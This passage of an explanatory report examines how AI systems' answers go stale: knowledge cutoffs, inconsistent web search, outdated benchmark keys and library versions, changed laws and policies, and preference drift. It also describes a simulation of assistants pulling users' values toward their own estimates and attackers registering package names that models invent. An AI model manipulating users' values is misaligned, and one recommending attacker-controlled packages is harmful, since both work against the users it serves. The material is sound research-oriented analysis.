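The first case fits the critic's view that an input is missing, while the second looks like a real change in the answer. But as Barboza and colleagues note, when the cause is unobserved, observational data alone cannot show that the mechanism stayed the same. They also consider it impractical to list every relevant variable in real settings, such as all those that affect prices or users' preferences.

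The distinction between the two cases also depends on which variables the analyst has listed. In another example from Barboza and colleagues, demand for a product depends only on its price until a new tax policy starts to affect it directly. They call this structural drift because the set of causes has changed. A critic could answer that the tax had always been a cause but had been zero until then. Both descriptions fit the same sales figures, so whether "the answer changed" or "part of the input was missing" is partly a choice of description. A guarantee depends on whether the system had the missing part and whether the test data covered it.

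The full state also never repeats, so overlap fails for every deployment input, including those whose answers have not changed. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) explains a related limit on dated data. Treating dated examples as identically distributed works if they are independent, or if the analyst can sample from many independent histories. With a single history, a narrow window around a date may contain many examples but little independent information, and a wider window mixes in other distributions. For example, if a million people ask the Riemann question in December, their questions all depend on one event.

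One example is a quantity that starts at −1 or +1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random moment. At any moment, half of all possible histories are at +1, so the distribution across histories never changes, even though every history contains a switch. Someone who observes only one history can therefore see the correct answer change suddenly while the process behind it remains stable.

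### What supplying context gains

Of the three readings, the middle one is the most useful in practice, because the correct answer seldom depends on the date itself. It depends on something that the date stands for, such as the tax rate in force. Write c for this context. If x and c together determine the correct response, the date can drop out of the weight:

w(x, c) = p_deploy(x, c) / p_test(x, c)

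Values of the missing input c can recur, unlike dates, and a tester can make them up. Suppose sales tax is 20% and the question is how much tax to add to a price of £200. The correct answer is £40, but it will be £44 if the rate rises to 22%. A test can't include real observations from next year, but it can include the same question with stated rates of 15%, 18%, 22% and 25%. It then covers next year's input if the government chooses any of those rates.

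This replaces the premise that the answer has not changed, which nobody can establish before release, with the premise that the model follows the context it is given, which a developer can test. In August, nobody could show that the answer to the Riemann question would still be no in December. But a tester could put a realistic report of a checked proof into the prompt and see whether the model answered yes, then substitute a report of a failed proof and see whether it answered no. How reliably models do this is an empirical question.

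The new premise covers only part of the error. Call the context adequate if, together with the prompt, it determines the correct response. A wrong answer then requires either inadequate context or a model that fails to follow adequate context, so

error ≤ share of prompts with inadequate context + share with adequate context that the model fails to follow

If 3% of prompts arrive with outdated or missing context, and the model mishandles adequate context on another 2%, at most 5% of the answers are wrong. Tests before release can estimate the 2% if their contexts resemble those in use. The tests should include surprising contexts, since a model that accepts a new tax rate might still dismiss a report that someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The 3% depends on events and on whoever keeps the documents up to date, so no test of the model measures it. Relying on the answers still means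 assuming that nothing relevant has changed, but the assumption is now about the supply of context, which people can inspect and correct without retraining the model.

### Four questions for any case

A dispute over whether some failure is "really" concept shift is easier to settle by asking these questions:

1. **Is the input the same?** Compare everything the system received, including any system prompt, date and search results. If these differ, P(y|x) may be fixed, and the thing to check is overlap.
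2. **Has the correct response changed?** Mark the old answer by the standard that applies today. Sometimes the old label was wrong from the start, which is an error in the test set and not a shift.
3. **Could available context have told the system?** Before 20 November 2026, no document could have contained the checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By the end of the next day, the certification was public, and a chatbot with a search tool could have found it.
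4. **Was such context represented in testing?** If the test included reports of newly settled conjectures, the score is some evidence about how the model treats this one. If every test prompt came without documents, the score covers only what the model learned in training, even if the deployed system can search the web.

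## How often do facts go stale in deployed models?

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stop changing when training ends, and the training data end earlier, at the knowledge cutoff. Developers release the model some months later, and people use it for a year or more. If a fact changes after the cutoff, the system can answer correctly only if it gets the new fact from another source. The number of outdated answers therefore depends on how old the data are, how quickly the facts change and how reliably the system looks them up.

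### The age of the training data

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model's training data cutoff as January 2026, its release date as 9 June 2026, and its earliest retirement date as 9 June 2027. By then, its newest training data will be more than 16 months old. If people used the model evenly over that year, its newest data would be about ten months old on average when they used it.

Other recent models have similar gaps, as the table below shows. Each gap runs from the end of the cutoff month. The dates for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. For Fable 5.2, the cutoff comes from Anthropic's *Models overview* and the release date from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. For GPT-6 Astra, the cutoff comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the launch date from LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026). For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cutoff comes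 from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, and the other date is the model card's, from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
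| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months |

The gap used to be longer for some models. Google's *Gemini models* lists a January 2025 cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google last updated in November 2025.

A newer model helps only the people who switch to it. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon will offer the model until at least 8 September 2027, 16 months after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page that postdates the release of Fable 5, still lists Claude Opus 3, whose data end in August 2023. Some developers don't get to choose whether to switch. Since October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has newer data but which developers may not have tested.

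The cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025, which would make the gap at release 19 months, rather than the 5 months implied by its official cutoff. Anthropic publishes both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and the date its training data end, although the two fall in the same month for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

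### When a chatbot does not search

Most chatbots can now search the web, so a model with old weights can still give current answers. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a case where this failed. On 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and some got it badly wrong. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened. Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, replied that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation.

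Wired used a version of ChatGPT with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024 and described such answers as expected behaviour for a model with old data. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed. When they gave ChatGPT the same prompt on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the error occurred because ChatGPT searches the web inconsistently.

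Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots don't do it for every question. An automatic router decides from the prompt and its context whether to search, and the companies don't disclose how their routers work. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it. In the Tow Center's view, a company that advertises live search but doesn't use it for a simple news question has sold a defective product.

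The comparison is good evidence that old data was not the only cause, but it does not isolate the router's effect. It rests on one answer from each date. By 5 January a search could find many more news reports, and OpenAI could have adjusted the system in the meantime.

This kind of error is to be expected more generally, because the system decides whether to search before it has seen the news. If the router relies on what a model learned before the cutoff, a question about Maduro's capture appears to have a false premise, and the system may not search. This mistake seems more likely the more surprising the event is. In the terms of the previous section, the context that reached the model was inadequate.

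### Ordinary questions, asked every day

A military raid is an extreme case. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on more ordinary questions. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, about 1,540 answers per chatbot, and graded the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was timeliness, meaning whether the answer was current and whether the chatbot indicated that its information might be old.

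Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Full Fact points out that such mistakes have real consequences when they concern people's rights or entitlements. Several chatbots also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The missing context in those cases is the user's location rather than the date, though the error can look like an outdated answer.

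Asking every day helps separate outdated weights from other causes of error. A system that relied only on its weights would tend to give the same outdated answer for all ten weeks. If the answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, something else must vary, such as whether the system searches or which pages it finds. Full Fact found a handful of clear inconsistencies, so the instability the Tow Center saw is not limited to breaking news. But Full Fact chose its 22 questions for their public importance, so we couldn't use an error rate on them to estimate the rate for everything people ask.

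### Outdated answer keys

Test sets go out of date as well. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this in five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used a language model, with human checks, to pick out the time-sensitive questions, those whose answers can change. They then looked up the current answers on Wikipedia, searching the wider web where that was not enough. Finally, they calculated the share of these questions whose current answer differed from the test's answer key.

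The table gives that share as of July 2025. The last column converts it to a rough yearly rate, 1 − (1 − D)^(1/n), where D is the share of answers that changed over n years. The formula assumes a constant rate of change.

| Benchmark | Released | Share of time-sensitive answers outdated | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 37% | 6% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 64% | 15% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24% | 5% |
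| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 37% | 14% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 28% | 15% |

These percentages are shares of the time-sensitive questions, not of the whole benchmark. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions were time-sensitive, 24% to 64% of those questions would be 2.4% to 6.4% of the whole benchmark.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks are more outdated, but the five figures do not show a clear trend. A 2019 benchmark has the lowest share, and TriviaQA, the oldest, has the same share as TruthfulQA, which is five years newer. A benchmark's topics seem to matter at least as much as its age. SelfAware took questions from older datasets, so its answers have had longer to change than its release date suggests. Its true yearly rate is therefore probably lower than the rate calculated from that date.

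Some of the measured change is probably error. When annotators checked 105 of the retrieved answers, about 90% accurately reflected the evidence the search found. The others could make an unchanged answer look outdated. The 64% figure for BoolQ is especially doubtful because its questions are yes-or-no, so random guesses would disagree with the key only half the time.

An outdated answer key penalises correct answers. SelfAware gives China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", so a model gets no credit for answering India, which is now correct. Across eight models, Jiang and colleagues found that this happened on between 8% and 24% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

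The penalty also differs between models, which can change their rankings. On Natural Questions, it was 24% for GPT-4o-mini and just under 10% for Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model. The size of this difference is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to extract current answers from the search results. When tested, GPT-4o-mini gave the extracted answer to nearly every outdated question in Natural Questions, which may be partly because the same model had done the extraction.

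BoolQ supplies a passage of text with each question, and an old passage makes outdated answers more likely. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the old answer key, but with the passages, they matched the old key 12.2 points more often.

Jiang and colleagues didn't test any large models or reasoning models, so the penalties they found may not apply to current systems. But researchers still use the old answer keys. Natural Questions and TruthfulQA each received more than 1,000 citations in 2024.

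### Code that used to be right

Programs depend on libraries, packages of code that other people maintain. Maintainers sometimes deprecate a function, which means they advise against using it and may later remove it. Code that calls the function was correct when it was written but fails after the removal. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, sent 439,138 prompts to four models from the GPT and Llama families. The models often recommended outdated components, including some that had since been deprecated or removed. Some references led to addresses that had moved, which attackers could exploit.

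In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one version of the experiment, the prompt asked the model to write a version number beside each library but let it choose the version. In 37% to 56% of the tasks, depending on the model, at least one of the chosen versions had a publicly known security flaw.

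These rates are probably higher than in everyday programming because Wang and colleagues included only libraries with at least one recorded flaw and sampled rare libraries about as often as common ones. They also assumed that a library without a version number was the latest release available in February 2026. This probably explains why Django 6.0.1 was the most frequent unsafe choice and appeared for all ten models, even though Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after nine of the models' cutoffs.

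A library version is a good example of concept shift, because it can be a sensible choice until somebody publishes a flaw in it. But about 82% of the flaws in the versions the models chose, counted separately for each model, were public before that model's cutoff, so later changes can account for only about 18%. In the 82%, the right answer had changed before the training data ended, and the model still gave the old one.

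Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because old versions dominate the training data. A release that has been popular for years appears in far more tutorials and project files than one from the month before the cutoff. Consistent with this, the typical version a model chose was 9 to 31 months older than the model's cutoff. For GPT-5.4, which had an August 2025 cutoff, the lag was about 16 months, so the typical library version it recommended was already almost two years old when the model came out in March 2026.

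Qwen3.5 has the latest cutoff of the models but also the longest lag, 31 months, so a later cutoff does not guarantee newer answers. Wang and colleagues got that cutoff by asking the model, which is not a reliable method, but the typical version it chose dates from June 2023 whatever its true cutoff is. Models may also give outdated answers about other facts that changed shortly before a cutoff, since the old answer has had years to accumulate mentions and the new one only weeks.

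Old package versions can also stop code from running. Python 3.12, released in October 2023, dropped a module called distutils that many older packages need to install. When Wang and colleagues tried to install the versions the models had chosen, this removal caused between 8 and 134 failures per model.

A second version of the experiment asked for a separate file listing the libraries and their versions. Most models then left out most of the version numbers. GPT-5.4 gave them for 6% of libraries, down from 95%, and the share of its tasks with a known flaw fell from 46% to 28%. When the file doesn't specify a version, the installer fetches the latest release, so the version comes from an up-to-date registry instead of the model. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, while supplying version constraints from an outside source substantially reduced the number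 of flaws.

### The share of real use affected

None of these studies measures how many real prompts have answers that change. Full Fact chose questions of public importance, Jiang and colleagues studied time-sensitive questions, and Wang and colleagues studied libraries with recorded flaws, so the prompts in each study are more likely than average to have outdated answers.

The missing number matters because the overall rate is a product:

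share of answers wrong because of outdated facts = share of prompts whose correct answer has changed since the cutoff × share of those on which the system fails to give the new answer

If 20% of prompts are time-sensitive, 10% of their answers change each year, and the model's training data are ten months old, then about 1.7% of prompts have a new correct answer. If the system finds and uses the new answer three times out of four, about 0.4% of all its answers are wrong because they are out of date. With 5% of prompts time-sensitive, the figure would be 0.1%, and with 40% and no search, it would be over 3%. The 10% is within the range that the benchmarks imply, but the other inputs are guesses.

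The total could be too low even if the estimate of each input is good, because news that changes an answer also leads more people to ask that question. A yearly rate based on a fixed list of questions misses these surges.

Developers have the records needed to measure both factors. They could take a random sample of prompts from their logs, have experts give the correct answer to each as of the cutoff and as of the day the user asked, and count how often the two answers differ. They could also check the logs for whether the system searched on those prompts and what it found.

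## What happens when rules and norms change?

It is fairly easy to settle whether a fact is outdated. Anyone can check whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, for example. Rules and norms change because people decide something or change their minds, and the correct response changes as a result. A new law takes effect on a published date, and a company can rewrite its policies overnight. Social norms change without anyone enacting the change, and people may disagree for years about whether a norm has changed.

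### Laws with a date of effect

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Suppose a recruitment firm asks a chatbot when these requirements will apply to its screening tool. For almost two years, the correct answer was 2 August 2026. Then an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old date. The EU delayed the requirements partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late.

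Giving the model today's date doesn't solve this problem and can cause the error. Suppose the firm asks, "Do the high-risk requirements apply to our tool today?" The correct answer was no on both 1 August and 3 August 2026. A model that had learned the original Act and knew the date would have answered correctly on 1 August but wrongly on 3 August, while one that assumed it was still 2025 would have been right on both days.

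Developers may be able to prepare for changes in law, unlike other kinds of concept shift, because legislators announce the date in advance, but legislators can also postpone it. If a developer had written a test question in 2025 whose answer switched from no to yes on the date then in the Act, the answer key would be wrong for 16 months, because the date is now 2 December 2027.

The best answer also started to change before the law did. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, negotiators agreed on the new dates on 7 May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June. On 1 July, the date in the law was still August 2026, but a lawyer who told the firm only that would have given poor advice. Even now, a complete answer needs more than a date, because if the firm's tool is on the market before December 2027, the requirements will generally apply only if its design changes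 significantly after that.

### Platform and developer policies

On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote the hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and renamed them "hateful conduct" rules. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) documented that the new text explicitly allows some posts that accuse people of mental illness because of their gender or sexual orientation. Fortune (2025) reported that users may now call gay people mentally ill, while Holocaust denial and blackface remain banned.

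If Meta had kept using a classifier trained on moderators' decisions from 2024, the classifier would have continued to flag posts that the new rules allow. Its score on a 2024 test set would have stayed as high as before. Correcting for label shift would not have fixed the problem, because it would have lowered the odds of a violation by the same factor for every post, including Holocaust denial, which is still banned. Moderation models that take the current policy as input along with each post can avoid this problem.

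The general definition hardly changed. Meta (2024) defined hate speech as direct attacks on people rather than on concepts or institutions, and Meta's *Hateful Conduct* defines hateful conduct the same way. The change was in the detailed permissions, so a model that had learned only the general definition would have had no basis for changing its verdicts. The Independent points out that the public text only summarises the much more detailed rules that moderators apply, so the deletion of a public example does not prove that moderators now allow it. An explicit new permission is much stronger evidence that they do.

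Such revisions are frequent. Meta's log lists 25 dated versions of the policy between May 2018 and February 2024, about one every three months, though some may have changed only the wording. A dataset of moderation decisions collected over several years therefore mixes labels made under many versions of the rules.

AI developers also revise the rules for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI instructed them not to produce content unsuitable for a professional setting, such as extreme gore. The version of 12 February 2025 allowed such material in appropriate contexts, including creative writing. If a novelist asked for an extremely gory battle scene, the correct response was a refusal or a milder scene under the first version and the requested scene under the later one, although neither the request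 nor any fact about the world had changed.

### Preference data record one moment

Developers teach a model much of its behaviour by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. They usually train a reward model on these comparisons, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, give the standard formula for the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2:

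P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The formula has no variable for time, so comparisons from 2022 and 2026 count as evidence about the same scores. Suppose 80% of annotators preferred a cautious answer to a blunt one in 2022, and only 20% do in 2026. With equal numbers of comparisons from both years, the best fit gives the two answers equal scores. The model then learns no preference between them, although annotators clearly favored one answer in each year.

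A change of annotators can also look like drift. If a developer moves annotation to another country, the preferred answer may change even though nobody has changed their mind. In the terms used earlier, the annotator's identity is then a missing part of the input.

Non-stationary direct preference optimisation, a method from 2024, deals with drift by giving older comparisons less weight. Ordinary direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, all with equal weight. The non-stationary version multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

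γ^age, where γ is a number between 0 and 1

If γ is 0.95 and age is in months, a year-old comparison counts 54% as much as a new one, and a three-year-old comparison 16% as much. Suppose a developer has three years of comparisons when the annotators' preference flips completely, and keeps collecting the same number each month. The new comparisons would take three years to outweigh the old ones without discounting, and 12 months with it.

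A smaller γ would make this faster but leave less data to learn from. At 0.95, even an endless record carries only as much weight as 20 months of fresh comparisons, and at 0.8 only as much as five. The discount also applies equally to every subject, so old comparisons about clear explanations of arithmetic lose weight as fast as those about contested social questions, although people's preferences about arithmetic explanations have probably not changed.

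Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, survey other approaches. Some researchers treat people's values as a hidden state that changes over time, which the system must infer from its observations. Others use historical texts to study how moral views have developed, or keep training the model on new feedback after release. Cai and colleagues warn that repeated updates can gradually overwrite behaviour that developers want to keep. Most existing remedies try to preserve a model's abilities in general, without prioritising those that matter for safety.

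### A simulation of changing values

An assistant that learns its user's values may also influence them. In July 2026, three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what happens when both change together. Three sets of numbers describe each user and assistant:

- **V** is the user's current values.
- **M** is the assistant's estimate of those values.
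- **E** is the set of values that would serve the user best in current social conditions.

At each step, E drifts or occasionally jumps. The user learns from experience, which moves V a fraction w of the way towards E. The assistant updates its estimate, moving M a fraction λ of the way towards V, while its influence on the user moves V a fraction α of the way towards M. Users also explore at random and move towards the average of their neighbours in a social network.

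Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that this use of the term is unusual. α measures how strongly the assistant pulls users towards its picture of their past values, not how well it follows their instructions.

The main simulations had 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, 60 value dimensions and 10,000 steps. Tomašev and colleagues varied α, λ, the strength of social influence, the speed of individual learning and the size of the jumps. As α rose, users fell further behind E and ended up with lower utility, which depends on how close they and their assistants are to E. With a larger α, the population also took longer to regain 90% of its earlier utility after a sudden jump. Recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1, so that influence was strong but the estimate was updated slowly.

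A calculation for a single user without neighbours shows why. Suppose E moves at a constant speed and the user has settled into following it at that speed. The assistant's estimate trails the user by 1/λ steps. The user's learning has to keep up with the drift and also overcome the assistant's backward pull, so

user's lag behind E, in steps = (1 + α/λ) / w

The table uses the paper's default values, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The last column comes from solving the same equations for a single jump in E, after which E stays constant.

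| Influence (α) | User's lag under steady drift | Share of the gap left 120 steps after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | less than 1% |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 steps | 37% |

An assistant that updates faster does less harm. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 120 steps to 40. But users have little reason to demand faster updates. The gap between the user and the assistant's estimate depends on λ and the speed of drift, not on α, so an assistant with more influence does not seem any more outdated to its users. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In one run with an extreme jump, strongly influenced users remained far from E and kept using their assistants heavily.

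They describe those users as trapped, but the run ended only 120 steps after the jump. As the table shows, the basic equations predict that a large gap would remain at that point and keep shrinking, so the run is better evidence of delay than of permanent lock-in. If institutions also follow people's values, E itself changes more slowly. Under the default parameter values, if E moves towards the population's average as fast as users learn, its long-run speed falls to half the outside drift when AI has no influence, and to a seventh when α is 0.5.

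The direction of the result follows largely from the assumptions, because the modellers gave the assistant only a pull towards the past. A real assistant might also tell its user about a new norm. The model's contribution is to show how the size of the delay depends on α, λ and w, which nobody has yet measured for real users.

### Learning a norm that nobody states

A system has to notice that a norm has changed before it can follow the new one. People seldom explain which norm someone has broken, and often respond with silence or exclusion. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models could learn a norm from such signals. A newcomer model joined a group that discussed difficult exam questions and followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others refused to share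 their reasoning. The 48 norms were deliberately arbitrary so that a model could not have learned them in training.

A newcomer that could see its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when it ran on a frontier model such as Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's answers to fit it. This helped considerably, but the results varied with the type of norm and the model the component used.

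In some tests, group members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as using a particular symbol or the word "velmish". The models copied these along with the real norm, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. The models kept copying habits even when Wynn and colleagues penalised unnecessary copying. A system that learned norms this way could easily mistake what people usually do for what they require.

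The hidden norms stayed fixed during the experiment, so it tested how models learn a new norm, not how they replace an old one. Replacing a norm that a model absorbed in training may be harder, because the old norm interferes with learning the new one.

### Should a system follow current norms?

Some researchers want AI systems to keep up with norms as they change. Tomašev and colleagues favour assistants that adapt over time, and Wynn and colleagues argue that norms change too fast, and differ too much between communities, for training data to capture them. Stanczak and colleagues compare training to an incomplete contract, and think AI systems should be able to fill the gaps as people do when a contract doesn't cover a situation, by using shared norms and institutions. A system that cannot do this will keep applying the standards of whoever labelled its data, even after those people have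 changed their minds.

The opposing view is that some commitments should stay fixed, because norms can change for the worse. A community may come to accept the harassment of a minority, and a system that learned norms from what people punish would learn to treat it as acceptable too. The DeepMind simulation cannot represent this case, because E is defined as the set of values that serves people best. If E were harmful instead, the 120-step lag would protect users. Tomašev and colleagues say they are making no ethical claims, and accept that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary.

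Another reason to hold some commitments fixed is that the AI may have caused the norm to change. Großmann (2026) calls this performative target shift in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, and suggests that widespread use of AI could make people more willing to let it act on its own. A system that followed the new norm would be meeting a standard it had helped to relax. People can also manipulate feedback, which is one reason Cai and colleagues want safety-relevant knowledge to stay stable as a model updates.

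But somebody has to choose which commitments to fix, and when. Großmann notes that views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were common a few decades ago may be unacceptable today. If developers had fixed a system's commitments in 1960, they might well have included some of those views. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can tell if a norm has improved or got worse without relying on the norms of a particular time.

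Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process rather than with a fixed list of values. He finds this more plausible than assuming that one value system is correct, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. The proposal works best for laws and company policies, which already have a procedure for changing them. For example, a developer could update a model's answers about hiring law to follow the EU's Official Journal while keeping a rule against deceiving users fixed. Informal norms have no such procedure, so the developer has to decide whose behaviour counts as evidence of a change.

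The remedy that Tomašev and colleagues propose depends on the same decision. They suggest reducing α when the user is far from E, and their simulation shows that this lets users adapt after a jump. They also found that the assistant's estimate must update faster, or the assistant later pulls the user back. The distance to E is known in the simulation, but in practice somebody would have to decide what the right values now are before the assistant could tell that its user was behind.

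### Who decides that an answer is stale?

Calling an answer stale implies that someone with the authority to change the standard has replaced it. That authority is clear for the AI Act, so the answer "2 August 2026" is out of date. Meta has authority over what it removes from its platforms, so the labels from 2024 are stale for measuring how well its classifiers enforce its current rules. A researcher who thinks the old definition was better can still use those labels to study how common posts that meet it have become.

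Suppose a classifier removes 1,000 posts that all broke the 2024 policy, but a new policy permits 100 of them. The classifier's precision, the share of removals that were correct, is 100% under the old policy and 90% under the new one. More data would not settle which figure to report, because the two policies define a correct response differently.

For social norms, people can disagree even about when the correct response changed. If 40% of people preferred the blunt answer in 2022 and 60% prefer it now, a developer who goes by majority opinion will consider the old comparisons out of date. A developer who wants an answer that most people on both sides can accept may see no reason to change the model. Großmann argues that whether a model is "misaligned" can be tested only if someone fixes the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time.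 By that standard, a model that refused to write the novelist's battle scene was following its specification correctly in January 2025 but making a mistake in March.

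## What happens when an adversary changes what an input means?

Attackers, unlike legislators, who don't change laws to make a chatbot wrong, change their behaviour in order to make a filter's verdict wrong. A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into giving up a password or money, and it only works if it gets past the filter. If filters treat clumsy writing as a warning sign, phishers have a reason to write better. Polished prose then becomes weaker evidence that an email is honest, even though honest people write as they did before.

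### When phishers learn to write well

Suppose a tenth of all messages are phishing, and polished prose appears in 60% of honest messages and 5% of phishing messages. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a polished message is phishing:

P(phishing | polished) = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.005 / 0.545 = 0.9%

Attackers then start to write well, and the 5% becomes 90%:

P(phishing | polished) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.09 / 0.63 = 14.3%

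A polished message is now almost 16 times as likely to be phishing as before, although phishing still makes up a tenth of all messages. The probability that a clumsy message is phishing has fallen from 20.9% to 2.7%.

This breaks both premises the correction methods rely on. P(y|x) has changed, because the same polished text is now more likely to be phishing. P(x|y) has changed too, because phishing messages look different. New label frequencies alone cannot explain this, because they would multiply the odds of phishing by the same factor for every message. Here the odds rise by a factor of 18 for polished messages and fall to about a tenth of their earlier value for clumsy ones.

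Consider a crude filter that blocks every clumsy message. The phishing it misses grows from 0.5% of all messages to 9%. Covariate weighting takes into account that polished messages now make up 63% of the total instead of 54.5%, and puts the missed phishing at 0.6%. The label shift estimator does even worse. The filter now blocks 37% of messages, so the estimator looks for the share s of phishing that would produce this figure:

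0.95 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s) = 0.37

The solution is s = −5.5%. An analyst who saw a negative share would know that the premise had failed, but software that replaced negative shares with zero would report no phishing.

In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) call a simultaneous change in P(x) and P(y|x) "dual change" and note that the error can rise, fall or stay the same. *ADAPT* (2025) describes malware as changing in both ways. This case seems to be normal in security, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues set it aside as rare.

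Real filters check more than how polished a message is, and the evidence on them is more encouraging. *CyberCane* (2026) tested detectors trained on human-written phishing on phishing written by language models. Their detection rates were within about two percentage points of their rates on new human-written phishing. A rule that only compared a message's words with those of known phishing found 27% of the model-written messages, down from 44% of the human-written ones. The rewriting had changed the wording but not what the messages tried to get people to do. So the calculation above applies to a filter that depends on a cue attackers can easily change.

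### Invented package names

Language models that write code sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. If a developer tries to install it, the installation fails, wasting a minute or so. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name on the main public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Once somebody does, the same command installs whatever that person uploaded. That person can therefore make a previously harmless suggestion dangerous.

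The suggestion was wrong on both days, but the harm it could cause changed. For a tool that decides whether a suggested command is safe to run, the correct verdict changed too. A test that counts every invented name as one error would give the model the same score on both days.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, mention packages that do not exist. In April 2026, each model answered about 40,000 programming prompts, for a total of 199,840 responses. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, depending on the model. The models invented 2,282 different names, 104 of which appeared in responses from all five.

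Within about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had been registered. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also register names to stop attackers from using them. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A name can therefore become dangerous, or stop being dangerous, while the model keeps suggesting it.

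The list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public for those six months, creating a natural experiment. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names were registered, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished names. This is some evidence that attackers don't quickly exploit every opportunity, but the groups were so small that the study could only have detected a rise at least as large as from 1% to about 10%.

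Checking that a package exists is a poor defence, because a dangerous name passes the check as soon as someone registers it. The package's creation date is more useful. Churilov compared it with the time of each response to separate names that were already registered from those registered later. An installation tool could use the same date to hold back very new packages for review. Registries can also block names, as PyPI does with a list of prohibited ones.

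Earlier versions of the study checked names against outdated package lists from 2025, which missed newer packages. They also counted some correct import statements as errors. Fixing these and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

### Ordinary words with hidden meanings

People who want to avoid moderation disguise what they write. Some respell a word, as in "coc@!ne", which creates an input that may be new to the moderation system. Others give an ordinary word a second meaning, which is closer to pure concept shift.

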